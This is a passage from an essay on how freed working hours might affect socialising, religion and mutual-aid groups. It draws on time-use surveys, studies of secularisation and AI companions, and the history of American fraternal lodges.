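Suppose an American's working week falls from 40 hours to Keynes's 15. The simplest way to guess how the other 25 would be spent is to assume that Americans would divide them as they divide their free time now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) draws on interviews with about 6,100 people aged 15 and over, who described what they had done the day before. In 2025 they averaged 5.16 hours a day of leisure and sport and 0.28 hours of organised civic and religious activity, or 5.44 hours in all. They spent 2.61 of those hours, or 48 per cent, watching television, which would amount to 12 of the 25 freed hours.

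Like the Japanese results, the American survey can be used to estimate marginal shares, because Americans work much less at weekends. Average work time falls from 4.26 hours on a weekday to 1.11 on a weekend day or holiday, a drop of 3.15 hours, while socialising rises from 0.44 hours to 0.92. Socialising's marginal share is therefore 0.48 divided by 3.15, or 15 per cent, and it would receive 3.8 of the 25 hours.

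| Use of the 25 hours | By current average shares, US | By marginal shares, US weekends | By marginal shares, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 12.0 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Socialising | 2.7 | 3.8 | not given separately |
| Religion | 0.6 | 1.4 | not given separately |
| Volunteering | 0.6 | 0.0 | not given separately |
| Sleep and personal care | none, by assumption | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| Everything else | 9.2 | 5.1 | 5.6, including the three above |

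The first column assumes that people would spend none of the freed time sleeping, which is plainly wrong. In Japan and on American weekends, people spent about a third of the freed time on rest and personal care. Another estimate for volunteering comes from trials of the four-day week, where it took up 2.5 per cent of the freed time, which would be about 38 minutes out of 25 hours.

Religion and volunteering together receive less than an hour and a half in either American column. That could still be a large change for a congregation, since Americans now average about 55 minutes of religious activity a week and another 1.4 hours would more than double it. Socialising would nearly double.

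The arithmetic extrapolates from small changes to much larger ones. Japanese adults gained about two hours a week. Tired people may well spend their first two free hours resting, and nobody has measured what they would do with the twentieth. Most congregations also hold their main service at the weekend, so giving someone Tuesday off would not create a service for them to attend that day.

### Free time that other people share

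Weekends also give most people free time at once, which a group needs in order to meet. Shorter working hours can make this shared time scarcer. If the twelve members of a choir each work only two days a week, on days their employers choose at random, the chance that all twelve are free on a given day is (5/7)¹², or about 1.8 per cent. They would have a day off in common in fewer than one week in eight. If they all worked forty hours from Monday to Friday, they could meet every Thursday evening.

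In 1929 the Soviet government began to replace the common day of rest with a staggered five-day week, as the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel describes in *The Seven Day Circle* (1985). It divided workers into five groups, each with its own day off, so that factories never had to close. The change also served the government's aim of ending Sunday worship. Workers now rested one day in five instead of one in seven, but husbands, wives and friends often had different days off. Workers complained that a holiday alone was no holiday. By the end of 1931 the government was restoring a common day of rest.

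Evidence from freer societies points the same way. *Time as a Network Good* (Young and Lim, 2014) found that even unemployed Americans feel much better at weekends, when other people have time to see them. *Keeping in Touch* (Merz and Osberg, 2006) found that people in German states with more public holidays also had fuller social lives on ordinary days, perhaps because friendships are easier to keep up when everyone is sometimes free at the same time.

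The repeal of American Sunday trading laws shows what can happen when a protected common time ends. Many states once had "blue laws" that kept most shops shut on Sundays, and they repealed them at different dates. *The Church versus the Mall* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2008) compared states before and after repeal. Church attendance and donations fell after repeal, and neither had been falling unusually fast before it. Drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious, closing about half of the gap in heavy drinking between them and other people. A later paper by Gruber, Hungerman and Alan Gerber, *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?* (2016), found that attendance fell by 5 per cent and election turnout by about one percentage point.

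Repeal could have had this effect because some people had to work in the newly opened shops, or because others preferred shopping to church. Only the first reason would disappear in a society without jobs. Gruber and Hungerman built their argument around the second, competition from other activities, which abundance would probably increase.

These results are weaker evidence about groups in general. Membership of secular organisations showed no comparable fall, presumably because a bowling league can meet on another evening, while most churches cannot move Sunday worship. Worship may therefore be unusually vulnerable when people lose shared free time. But a religion with set times for its members to stop all other activities gives them shared time that does not depend on the law or on employers.

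### Why Americans left their clubs

The political scientist Robert Putnam studied a much larger decline. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), he reported that Americans had attended about twelve club meetings a year in the mid-1970s but only five by 1999. They also had friends to their homes about 45 per cent less often. Putnam tried to say how much each cause had contributed:

- pressure of time and money, including the strain on couples who both work: no more than 10 per cent
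- suburbs, commuting and sprawl: about another 10 per cent
- television and other electronic entertainment: perhaps 25 per cent
- the replacement of a very active older generation by less active children and grandchildren: perhaps half

Putnam presented these as rough guesses. The last two overlap, because the less active generations were also the first to grow up with television. He also found that people who worked long hours were no less involved in civic life than others, and tended to watch less television instead.

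If Putnam was about right, lack of time was a minor cause of the decline, and more free time would do little to reverse it. But his figure for time pressure may be too low. Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Understanding the American Decline in Social Capital*, found that the largest falls were in entertaining and visiting at home, and linked them to the growing number of women in paid work. They thought the declines in volunteering and membership were smaller, and explained them mostly by widening differences between neighbours, especially in income. On their account, extra time might revive entertaining at home but not membership of local groups.

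The half that Putnam attributed to generational change still needs explaining, because knowing who stopped joining doesn't tell us why. Putnam suggested that the Second World War had given the older generation a habit of common effort, which would be bad news for a peaceful society of abundance. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, in *Diminished Democracy* (2003), put more weight on organisations. She argued that educated Americans left the lodges and federations where they had met people of other classes, and founded professionally run groups that asked members for money but rarely asked them to attend. On that view, people with more free time may find no meetings to go to.

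Critics also asked whether television draws people away from clubs or only occupies those who would have stayed at home anyway. Natural experiments suggest it draws some people away. In *The Impact of Television* (1986), Tannis MacBeth Williams and colleagues studied a Canadian town that had no television until 1973 because of poor reception. Residents had been more active in community life than people in two similar towns, and became less active once television arrived. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), Olken compared Indonesian villages where mountains blocked the signal to different degrees. People in villages with better reception watched and listened more, and took part in fewer social activities.

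Americans have continued to see less of one another since Putnam wrote. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that over 20 years the average time spent socialising fell from 45 to 35 minutes a day, and from an hour to 35 minutes among those aged 15 to 24. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 30 per cent of people socialised on an average day in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2015.

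Longer working hours are a poor explanation for the fall in socialising, since American working hours have hardly changed. Some socialising may now be recorded in other categories of the survey. The survey counts socialising only when it is face to face and the main activity, so dinner with friends can be recorded as eating, and phone calls and messages have their own category. This would explain more of the fall if people had recently started eating out together much more, but a switch from visiting friends to messaging them would still mean less time together in person.

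### Screens and AI companions

Time spent on games and leisure computing, including social media, rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Time spent socialising fell by half as much, 6 minutes a day, over the same decade. The two changes may have occurred among different people, but 15- to 19-year-olds spend an hour and a half a day on games and leisure computing and belong to the group whose socialising fell fastest.

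Better evidence that screens displace time with other people comes from Britain, where the speed of an early broadband connection depended on how far a house was from the local telephone exchange. Planners laid out the network in the 1930s without knowing who would later want the internet, so distance was almost random. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, found that faster access reduced several kinds of offline contact and civic involvement.

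Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, call an activity a leisure luxury if people increase it more than proportionally when their total leisure increases, so it takes up a larger share of added leisure than of existing leisure. Gaming and other recreational computing fitted that description for American men in their twenties. Dividing 25 freed hours according to current habits would therefore underestimate how much time this group would spend on them.

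Television and games compete for hours that people might have spent together. AI companions, chatbots that people use for conversation and friendship, compete for those hours too and also offer company. They never cancel or need a lift, and they are available at any hour, which becomes a greater advantage over human friends as people's schedules diverge.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. Roughly a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends. Yet 80 per cent spent more time with friends than with companions, so for most of them companions had not replaced friends. The systems have improved a great deal since then.

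Studies of chatbots and loneliness have had mixed results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier by the end and socialised less with other people. The experiment assigned people to types of chatbot and conversation but let them choose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

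Both results could be right, since a companion that comforts someone tonight can also make it easier to stay home tomorrow. Even a companion that only helped its users could be a problem for groups. Loneliness is one reason people join a choir or a congregation, and someone who has found relief at home has less reason to go. If that person never joins, the group's other members lose out too, although none of them chose the companion.

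## Material security and religion

People join congregations out of fear as well as loneliness. For most of history a bad harvest, a fever or a difficult birth could easily kill someone, and religions offered protection, explanations and practical help. If people pray mainly because they are afraid, a society that guarantees everyone food, housing and medicine may lose its congregations even if nobody changes their mind about the arguments for God.

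The political scientists Norris and Inglehart (2004), in *Sacred and Secular*, made this idea into a theory. They defined existential security as the feeling that survival is secure enough to take for granted, and argued that it weakens religion in four steps:

1. Economic growth, public health care and welfare states protect most people from destitution and early death.
2. Children who grow up with this protection feel less need for the reassurance that religion offers.
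3. They largely keep the outlook they formed when young, so the change appears between generations more than within one person's life.
4. As older generations die, religious practice falls in the country as a whole.

The last two steps make the process slow. Suppose a country has six adult generations of equal size, each covering ten years, and weekly attendance at services drops by five percentage points per generation, from 50 per cent among the oldest to 25 per cent among the youngest. The national rate is 37.5 per cent. Even if every later generation also attends at 25 per cent, the national rate will fall for another fifty years as they replace the older ones. On this theory, if a society reached abundance in 2040, the full effect on its religions would not appear until well after 2100.

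### The evidence from comparing countries

Religious practice is much more common in poor countries than in rich ones. In Norris and Inglehart's surveys, about 44 per cent of people in agrarian societies attended a service every week, against about 20 per cent in the richest, post-industrial ones. *Rising Security and Religious Decline* (Molteni, 2024) reviews two decades of later research and reports that people also tend to be more religious in countries with lower incomes, shorter lives, more inequality, less welfare spending and more experience of war or natural disaster. In response to the criticism that national income is a crude measure of security, Norris and Inglehart used a more direct measure of poverty in *Are High Levels of Existential Security Conducive to Secularization?* and again found that insecurity and religion went together.

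These conditions usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Poor countries tend to have less schooling and more people living in villages, and Molteni notes that many researchers had to leave some conditions out of their models because the data could not separate them. Comparing countries at one moment also doesn't show that a country will become less religious as it becomes safer. Molteni cites a study of change over time by Ingrid Storm, in which economic growth no longer predicted religious decline after Storm allowed for other changes over the same years, but rising government spending on social benefits still did. If that holds generally, how a society distributes its machines' output could affect religion more than how much they produce.

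The relationship is also weaker among rich countries. Molteni found that the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, was more closely tied to religiosity in the poorest countries than in the richest. Security may therefore have already had most of its effect in Sweden or Japan, so abundance would change religiosity less there than in Nigeria.

Molteni distinguishes economic insecurity, such as poverty or unemployment, from existential insecurity, such as serious illness or the death of someone close. If machines did all the work, they could end economic insecurity but leave much of the existential kind. A widow with a secure income still has to bury her husband, and if people value religion mostly for help at such times, it could survive the end of poverty quite well.

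### Inglehart's later findings

Inglehart returned to the question in *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), using surveys from 49 countries. People in 33 of these countries became more religious between 1981 and 2007. Between 2007 and about 2019, people in 43 of them became less religious, and Inglehart found the largest change in the United States.

The simplest version of the theory does not easily explain such a fast change. The period included a global financial crisis, and 43 countries are unlikely to have become so much safer in twelve years. Inglehart's fuller explanation was that where many infants die, a society needs women to have many children, so religions enforce rules about divorce, abortion, contraception and homosexuality that keep birth rates high. Once most children survive, the rules lose this purpose. People learn them young, so support falls slowly at first, then much faster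 once most people reject the rules and the pressure to conform works against them. This could explain the sudden drop, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can predict when a country will reach the tipping point.

Inglehart thought that secure people stay interested in the questions religions try to answer. The University of Michigan's *Church attendance drops* summarises research he did with Wayne Baker on 20 rich democracies. Attendance had fallen in 16. The share of American adults who attended at least monthly, for example, fell from 60 per cent in 1981 to 55 per cent in 1998. Yet in most industrial societies a growing share of people said they spent time thinking about the meaning and purpose of life.

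This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that people freed from work will turn to study. It is less encouraging for congregations, since people can think about the meaning of life alone. Thinking about it more often may also mean that they have not found an answer.

### Which parts of religion go first

*The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) compares adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries by whether they attend worship every week, consider religion very important, and identify with any religion. The results suggest that participation declines first, then the importance people give religion, and finally belonging.

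Senegal is near the start of this sequence. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 78 per cent of older adults there attend worship weekly, and that the share is 14 percentage points lower among younger adults. Almost everyone in both groups still identifies as Muslim and considers religion very important. In Denmark, near the end of the sequence, older and younger adults differ mostly in whether they identify with a religion.

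Stolz and colleagues explain the order of decline by how much each part of religion demands. Attending a service takes much of a morning, while calling oneself a Lutheran takes no time. They also suggest that the decline passes from parents to children because children are more likely to believe what adults teach if the adults back it up with actions that are hard to fake. Parents with other sources of help may keep teaching the faith but attend services less, so their children take it less seriously.

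If this order is right, people give up the most communal part of religion first. A country's congregations could shrink while nearly everyone there still claimed a religion in the census.

However, part of the pattern is arithmetic. Across the 111 countries, an average of 40 per cent of people attended services weekly, 54 per cent considered religion very important and 88 per cent identified with a religion. Almost everyone in Senegal identifies as Muslim, so old and young can differ little in belonging. So few people in Denmark attend weekly that the age groups can differ little in attendance. If countries are ranked from most to least religious, any three measures with such different averages would tend to produce gaps in this order.

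Showing that countries move through the stages requires following them over time. Stolz and colleagues did this for 17 countries and found the same order, but their data covered about 40 years of a process they estimate takes close to 250. South Africa did not fit the model, as it became more religious on all three measures. Russia, Georgia and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities do not fit it either, perhaps because a religious revival followed decades of repression. Traditionally Muslim countries show only the first two stages so far.

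Stolz and colleagues also leave open what causes the decline. It is correlated with human development, but that correlation would also appear if the cause were schooling or competition from secular institutions rather than material security.

### Whether the decline has stopped

Religious affiliation and daily prayer in the United States have changed little since 2020. The share of adults who identify with a religion fell from 83 per cent in 2007 to 77 per cent in 2014 and 71 per cent in 2020, but was still 70 per cent in 2026, according to Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026), which reports Pew's surveys. The share who pray daily fell from 48 to 47 per cent between 2020 and 2026.

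This is weaker evidence against Norris and Inglehart than it seems. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* explains that religion declined earlier because less religious generations were replacing more religious ones and because people in every generation were becoming less religious as they aged. Only the second trend has clearly stopped, and the first works slowly. Over six years, people coming of age replace perhaps one adult in twelve. In 2025, 83 per cent of the oldest adults identified with a religion, compared with 55 per cent of those aged about 23 to 30. Replacing a twelfth of adults at those rates would lower the national figure by about 2.3 percentage points (28 ÷ 12). The surveys found a fall of one point, and sampling error could account for much of the difference.

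The youngest adults are the best reason to doubt that the decline will continue. Religion Unplugged's *US Religious Attendance Holds Steady, With Mixed Results For Young Adults* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of Americans born between 2004 and 2008 attend services at least monthly, compared with 33 per cent of all adults and 27 per cent of those born between 2000 and 2003. But Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, finds no clear evidence that any generation that Pew can follow over time has become more religious in recent years.

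Young adults have started out relatively observant before. In 2007, 52 per cent of the youngest adults attended services monthly, three points more than the next-oldest group, but by 2014 they had fallen behind that group. Pew points out that many people aged 18 to 22 still live with their parents and follow the family's habits. That may fully explain the youngest group's current lead, though at 14 points it is much wider than in 2007.

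Recent, widely reported claims of a Christian revival in Britain rested on bad data. A Bible Society report of 2025 claimed that churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 had risen from 4 to 16 per cent in six years, as Fowle recounts in Premier Christianity. The society withdrew the report after the polling company YouGov found apparently fraudulent responses in its survey. NatCen's *No revival in sight*, which uses random samples of the population, found that 5 per cent of British adults attended a Christian service weekly in 2025, down from 8 per cent in 2018. Attendance among people aged 70 and over fell from 18 per cent in 2017 to 9 per cent in 2025. Among those under 35 it was 4 per cent, about the same as before, so some congregations may look younger only because they have lost older members.

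NatCen attributes much of the recent loss to the Covid-19 pandemic, even though fear might be expected to make people more religious. *In Crisis, We Pray* (2021), by the economist Jeanet Bentzen, reports that Google searches for prayer rose to the highest level on record across 95 countries in the first months of the pandemic. One explanation is that people prayed more at home while the churches were shut, and some of them lost the habit of going.

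### What happens when incomes change

A country's wealth and religiosity could be correlated because a third factor affects both. Several economists have therefore looked for events that made some people richer, poorer or less safe for reasons unrelated to their faith.

Daniel Chen's *Club Goods and Group Identity* (2010) studies how the Indonesian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 affected Koran study. When the currency collapsed, the price of rice soared. Families that owned rice land were partly protected, while people on fixed wages, such as civil servants, became much poorer. A household became about 2 percentage points more likely to increase its study of the Koran for each dollar it lost in monthly non-food spending per person. The average loss was nearly five dollars. The effect was much smaller where people could borrow money, which suggests that hard-hit families wanted help from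 a religious group as well as comfort.

In Ecuador, extra income led families to go to church more often, the opposite of what Chen's result would suggest. *The Effect of Income on Religiousness* (Buser, 2014) studied a government cash transfer worth about $35 a month after the rules on who could receive it changed. It compared families just below the new poverty line, who qualified, with otherwise very similar families just above it, who did not. The families with the extra income were also more likely to belong to an evangelical community rather than the mainstream Catholic church. A possible reason is that taking part costs money, for bus fares, decent clothes and the collection plate, and evangelical churches often ask members for a share of their income.

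American evidence is consistent with Chen's findings. Silveus and Stoddard, in *Identifying the causal effect of income on religiosity*, used variation across states and years in the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment that tops up low wages. Income and religiosity were almost unrelated in the raw data, but extra income from the credit considerably reduced religious attendance among people on low incomes. But only people with earnings can claim the credit, so it may have drawn some parents into jobs with Sunday shifts. Those parents would have stopped attending because they had less time, not because they felt more secure.

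In *Not the Opium of the People* (2013), Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found no effect of income on Protestant church attendance in up to 175 Prussian counties between 1886 and 1911. Attendance fell over the period as incomes rose, and it was lower in richer counties. But it did not fall faster in the counties whose incomes grew faster. In later work on German cities with Markus Nagler, they found that attendance fell where more pupils went on to advanced schools. Schooling may therefore explain some of what Norris and Inglehart attribute to security.

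Disasters are a more direct test than income of whether fear makes people more religious. In *Acts of God?* (2019), Bentzen combined surveys from districts around the world with earthquake records. People became more religious after a recent earthquake in their district, and the increase was larger where earthquakes were rare and therefore surprising. The effect was stronger for belief than for churchgoing and faded within about a decade. Yet the children of immigrants to Europe were more religious if their parents came from earthquake-prone countries, even though the children had grown up somewhere safer. This suggests that families can pass on their faith long after they have left the danger that encouraged it.

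Similarly, Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone (2025) report that attendance at religious services rose in response to wars and depressions in a large sample of countries.

The findings are more consistent on danger than on money. War and earthquakes make people more religious, at least for a while. A sudden loss of income did the same in Indonesia. Similarly, Costa, Marcantonio and Rocha found in *Stop Suffering!* (2023) that Pentecostal churches in Brazil grew more in the regions hurt most by the country's opening to foreign trade. Gains in income have no consistent effect. A family in Ecuador with another $35 a month is still poor, so Buser's result is weak evidence about people who can take survival for granted.

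None of these studies tests the second step of the theory, which concerns children who grow up secure, because the adults in them had formed their outlook years earlier. A proper test would need a policy that made some children's lives secure and left out similar children, and would compare the two groups about thirty years later.

### Rich societies that stayed religious

In 2018 Pew compared 102 countries and found that only the United States was above average in both wealth and daily prayer. Norris and Inglehart attribute Americans' religiosity to inequality and a limited welfare state. They argue that Americans who can lose their health insurance along with their jobs are less secure than the country's average income suggests.

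This explanation does not easily account for why rich Americans are religious, since they have little reason to fear a hospital bill. *Economic Inequality, Relative Power, and Religiosity* (Solt, Habel and Grant, 2011) found that both rich and poor people are more religious in unequal countries. The paper suggested that the wealthy encourage religion because it makes the poor less inclined to demand a larger share of wealth. Another possibility is that people respond to the risks others face as well as their own, so even the well-off feel insecure in a society where others can become much poorer.

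Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait are harder for this theory to explain. They have high incomes, free health care and often an undemanding government job. They are about as close as any modern population has come to having a secure income without much need to work, yet most of them remain devout. Norris and Inglehart allow for such cases in the chapter *Comparing Secularization Worldwide*, arguing that a society's cultural legacy and religious traditions matter as well as its security. They could add that the wealth is only two or three generations old. Both replies are reasonable, but if tradition can delay the effect of wealth for that long, the theory is a poor guide to any particular religion.

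Israel is an exception for another reason. Younger Israelis are about as religious as their elders, and Hackett (2025) notes that many of them are the children of Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox Jews. Stolz and colleagues add that these families have more children than secular ones. The fourth step of the theory assumes that each new generation comes evenly from the whole population. If religious families have three times as many children and keep most of them in the faith, generational replacement can make a rich country more religious.

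Inglehart observed that women in some rich countries were having as few as 1.2 children while women in low-income countries had five or six, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M World Values Study explores why religion endures*. The share of the world's people with traditional religious values was therefore growing, even as security weakened religion within individual countries.

The sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke rejected secularisation theory outright. They argued that people's demand for religion stays about the same while the supply varies. In their view, a state church with a guaranteed income grows lazy, like any monopoly, while churches that compete for members work harder to attract them. Their best evidence was American church membership, which they estimated rose from 17 per cent of the population in 1776 to 62 per cent in 1980, while the country became much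 richer.

Elsewhere, competition predicted religious participation poorly. In *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation* (2001), Chaves and Gorski reviewed the published tests and concluded that places with more religious variety do not generally have more worshippers. Voas, Olson and Crockett then showed in 2002 that the usual way of measuring variety produces correlations with attendance even when variety and attendance do not affect each other. Recent American history is also hard to explain with Stark and Finke's theory, since affiliation has fallen by 13 points since 2007 although American churches compete as freely as ever.

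But what churches do can strongly affect attendance. Barro and colleagues found that Catholic attendance fell around the world relative to that of other denominations after the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965), which changed the Mass and relaxed many Catholic rules. Catholics had not become more secure than Protestants, so security cannot explain the difference.

### Affluence and the ascetic religions

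Some researchers think affluence helped create several major religions. Between about 500 and 300 BCE, movements that praised self-discipline and moral conduct over wealth and sacrifice arose in Greece and the eastern Mediterranean, northern India and China. *Increased Affluence Explains the Emergence of Ascetic Wisdoms and Moralizing Religions* (Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues, 2015) compared these regions with other ancient societies and found that the best predictor of such movements was how much energy people used, counting food, fuel and fodder. The movements became likely once energy use passed about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day, while population and the size of states were poor predictors.

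Baumard and colleagues offered a psychological explanation. People who are short of food reasonably focus on immediate needs, and they ask their gods for rain and victory. People with more to spare can be patient and restrained, and they become interested in teachings that praise these qualities. If this is right, people in a rich society might become newly interested in renunciation, and religions that teach people to want less would do best.

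The evidence comes from a handful of regions that had some contact, and the energy figures are rough estimates. Researchers using Seshat, a large database of historical societies, have disputed the conclusion. Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues (2018) found that many of the supposedly new ideas had appeared earlier or in other places, which undermines the timing that affluence is meant to explain. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested several causes of belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. They concluded that warfare between groups was the main cause and that the resources to support it were secondary.

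The Seshat researchers withdrew an earlier paper on moralising gods, which *Nature* had published in 2019, after critics showed that its result depended on treating missing records as evidence that people did not believe in such gods. Ancient societies without writing left few traces of what they thought about divine punishment, so neither side has data that can settle the matter.

Purzycki and colleagues (2018) independently tested Baumard's psychological explanation by interviewing 592 people in eight societies, from city-dwellers to foragers. They found no reliable link between material security and belief in a moralising god. This counts against Baumard's explanation more than against the historical pattern, which could have another cause.

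Baumard's claim is compatible with Norris and Inglehart's because the two claims concern very different levels of wealth. Americans use roughly ten times as much energy as the ancient threshold. Moderate affluence might have encouraged moral religions, while much greater security might now be weakening them. Nobody has evidence about a third stage, in which people are secure without having to work.

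### National wealth and meaning in life

People in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives on average, as Stevenson's data showed, but they are less likely to feel that their lives have meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener reported this in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), using a Gallup poll that asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion accounted for much of the difference, since poor countries were more religious and people in religious countries were more likely to say their lives had meaning. Suicide rates were also higher in countries where fewer people said this.

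This is consistent with Inglehart's finding that people in rich countries think about the meaning of life more than they used to. Gallup asked whether people had a purpose, whereas Inglehart's surveys asked how often they thought about it. People whose purpose seems obvious may have little reason to wonder about it.

A yes-or-no question is a crude measure, and words such as "purpose" are hard to translate exactly. For the Global Flourishing Study, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues asked more than 200,000 people in 22 countries for ratings from 0 to 10, and they plan to question the same people every year. In the first main results, published in 2025, richer countries tended to score higher on finances and on how people rated their lives, but lower on meaning. Indonesia scored highest on the overall index and Japan lowest. In most of the countries, people who attended religious services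 weekly reported more flourishing than those who never went.

Twenty-two countries are too few to establish the effect of national wealth, and Israel, which is rich, came second overall. The link with attendance may also be partly a selection effect, because people who are ill or miserable are less likely to attend services. Repeated interviews will help, since they can show whether people who start attending go on to feel better than similar people who don't.

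Religion may be why people in poor countries report more meaning in their lives. If so, a secure society could keep that meaning by keeping its congregations. But life in a poor country also gives people other reasons to think they matter, such as a field to plant or a mother without a pension who needs their support. Abundance would take many of those reasons away, from believers too. Nothing in the surveys suggests that most people would then find their lives pointless. *The Complex Relationship Between Religion and Purpose*, by Crabtree and Pelham, reports that in Gallup surveys of 84 countries, more than eight in ten people said their lives had an important purpose, whether or not they belonged to a religion. Those without a religion were more than twice as likely as others to say their lives lacked one.

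## Groups held together by mutual aid

A family without savings or a pension needs other people's help to get through a bad year. It can secure that help by promising the same in return. For example, members of a group can each pay a little every week into a common fund and draw on it if they fall ill or lose a job. This works even if the members are neither rich nor especially kind, because whoever gives this winter may need the money next winter.

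A mutual sick-pay fund needs members who know one another. People who suspect they are already ill have the most reason to join, and sick pay gives everyone a reason to stay off work longer than they need to. A distant insurance company has trouble detecting either problem. Workmates know who is faking, and when they visit a sick member they can both comfort him and check on him. They also have to meet to collect dues and vote on claims, and over the years many become friends. People are less willing to cheat their friends, so these friendships make the insurance cheaper to run.

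### When insurance becomes free

Suppose 100 workers live near a lodge whose hall costs $180 a year. Sick pay costs the lodge $10 a year per member and is worth $16 to each worker, a gain of $6. Each worker would pay $5 a year to avoid the trouble of going out on lodge nights. The value they place on other members' company is spread evenly from nothing to $10 a year.

If 90 of the 100 workers join, each pays $2 towards the hall. A member gains $6 from the insurance and loses $7 in rent and trouble, so joining makes sense for anyone who values the other members' company at $1 or more. Ninety of the workers do, so the lodge has 90 members.

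Now the government gives everyone the same sick pay, and the lodge collects only the rent for its hall. At $2 each, the company has to be worth $7 to a member, which covers the rent and $5 for the trouble of going out. Only 30 workers value it that highly. But 30 members would have to pay $6 each, and nobody values the company at $11. The lodge closes, even though half the workers value the company at $5 or more and could still meet if somebody lent them a room.

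Abundance might also make lodge nights less tiring to attend. If people without jobs considered attending only $1 worth of trouble, the lodge could keep its hall with 60 members who each paid $3 toward the rent and valued the company at $4 or more. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. A group can survive the loss of its material purpose if enough people like the company and the fixed costs are low.

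### Lodges and their rituals

The British called these groups friendly societies, and Americans usually called them fraternal societies. *Reciprocal Aid* (Shepherd, 2024) gives American membership as six million in 1899 and almost 10.6 million in 1907, though some people belonged to several societies. *From Mutual Aid to the Welfare State* (Beito, 2000) estimates that at least one American man in three was a member in 1920. By then the societies' members held more than $9 billion of life insurance. Some societies ran hospitals, orphanages and homes for the elderly. The Modern Woodmen of America described its members harvesting a sick neighbour's wheat and rebuilding a house after a fire.

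Most lodges had elaborate rituals. Beito's essay *From Mutual Aid to Welfare State* (2000) describes how new members of the Independent Order of Saint Luke, a black society for both men and women, wore a torn white robe, made a symbolic journey to Jerusalem, and swore to stand by one another as brothers and sisters. Such an oath is useful to people who will have to rely on each other's money. But some of the most ritualistic societies, such as the Freemasons, had no fixed schedule of benefits, so insurance cannot be the only reason people wanted ritual.

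The historian Mark Carnes thought that lodge rituals gave Victorian men a masculine substitute for emotionally distant fathers. Another historian, Mary Ann Clawson, put more emphasis on class. Beito objects that women, black Americans and immigrants also joined in large numbers, and that neither theory explains why the lodges spent so much on welfare. This is a good objection to Carnes's theory as a general account, but it doesn't show that most members joined for the insurance.

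### Why the lodges declined

Membership of six large fraternal orders, including the Masons, the Odd Fellows and the Moose, fell from 7.2 million in 1930 to 4.7 million in 1940. Membership of orders that sold life insurance fell from 10.1 million to 7.8 million. Many unemployed members could not pay their dues, but earlier slumps had not reduced membership in this way. The life insurance orders had grown from 3.6 to 4.9 million members between 1893 and 1897, probably the worst years of the 1890s depression. Beito thinks the slump of the 1930s lasted too long for people to keep up their payments by borrowing or drawing on savings.

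Beito mainly blames the welfare state for the lodges' failure to recover afterwards. "Mutual aid was a creature of necessity," he writes, and that necessity had gone. Some lodge officials had expected this. In 1915 the magazine of the Fraternal Order of Eagles warned that state benefits were weakening the order's appeal and that "no fraternity can depend entirely on its recreational features to attract members." The Eagles nevertheless campaigned for public pensions, and Franklin Roosevelt credited them with doing more than anyone to show the need for them.

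The dates fit this explanation only partly. Membership in the life insurance orders had already fallen to 7.6 million by 1935, the year of the Social Security Act, and it grew slightly over the next five years. The economist Herbert Emery raises a bigger difficulty in a review of Beito's book, *Fraternal Societies* (2000), which is that sick pay declined before there was any public alternative. The Odd Fellows had called it their "distinguishing characteristic" in 1863, but they let its value erode for at least three decades and stopped requiring lodges to offer it in 1925. The Knights of Pythias had dropped their own requirement in the 1890s. Emery's later article, *From Defining Characteristic to Vitiation of Principle* (2006), concludes that the Odd Fellows' members no longer wanted the insurance much.

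Older members with savings and grown children may have needed sick pay less. If so, rising prosperity was reducing mutual aid before the state did, and general abundance would reduce it further. But the Odd Fellows remained one of the largest orders even as their sick pay lost value, which suggests many members had other reasons to stay.

The Moose are another case that fits Beito's thesis poorly. Their membership halved between 1930 and 1936, from about 541,000 to 266,000, although they nearly doubled their spending per member on sick pay and funerals between 1929 and 1935. In 1953 they let each lodge decide whether to offer these benefits, partly because of social security. By 1996 they had 1.7 million members, more than at any time in the 1920s or 1930s. The figures may not count exactly the same branches, and the order still ran a children's home and a retirement community. Even so, it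 was thriving on companionship and charity after it had largely stopped insuring its members against illness.

Commercial insurance and new entertainment probably contributed to the lodges' decline too. Americans held 5.6 million more ordinary commercial life policies in 1940 than in 1930, so many still wanted insurance, which they could now get without attending a meeting. Doctors' associations also punished members who took contracts from lodges, making it harder for lodges to offer cheap medical care. Beito lists radio and films among the causes but doesn't estimate how many members they drew away.

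### Groups that grew with the state

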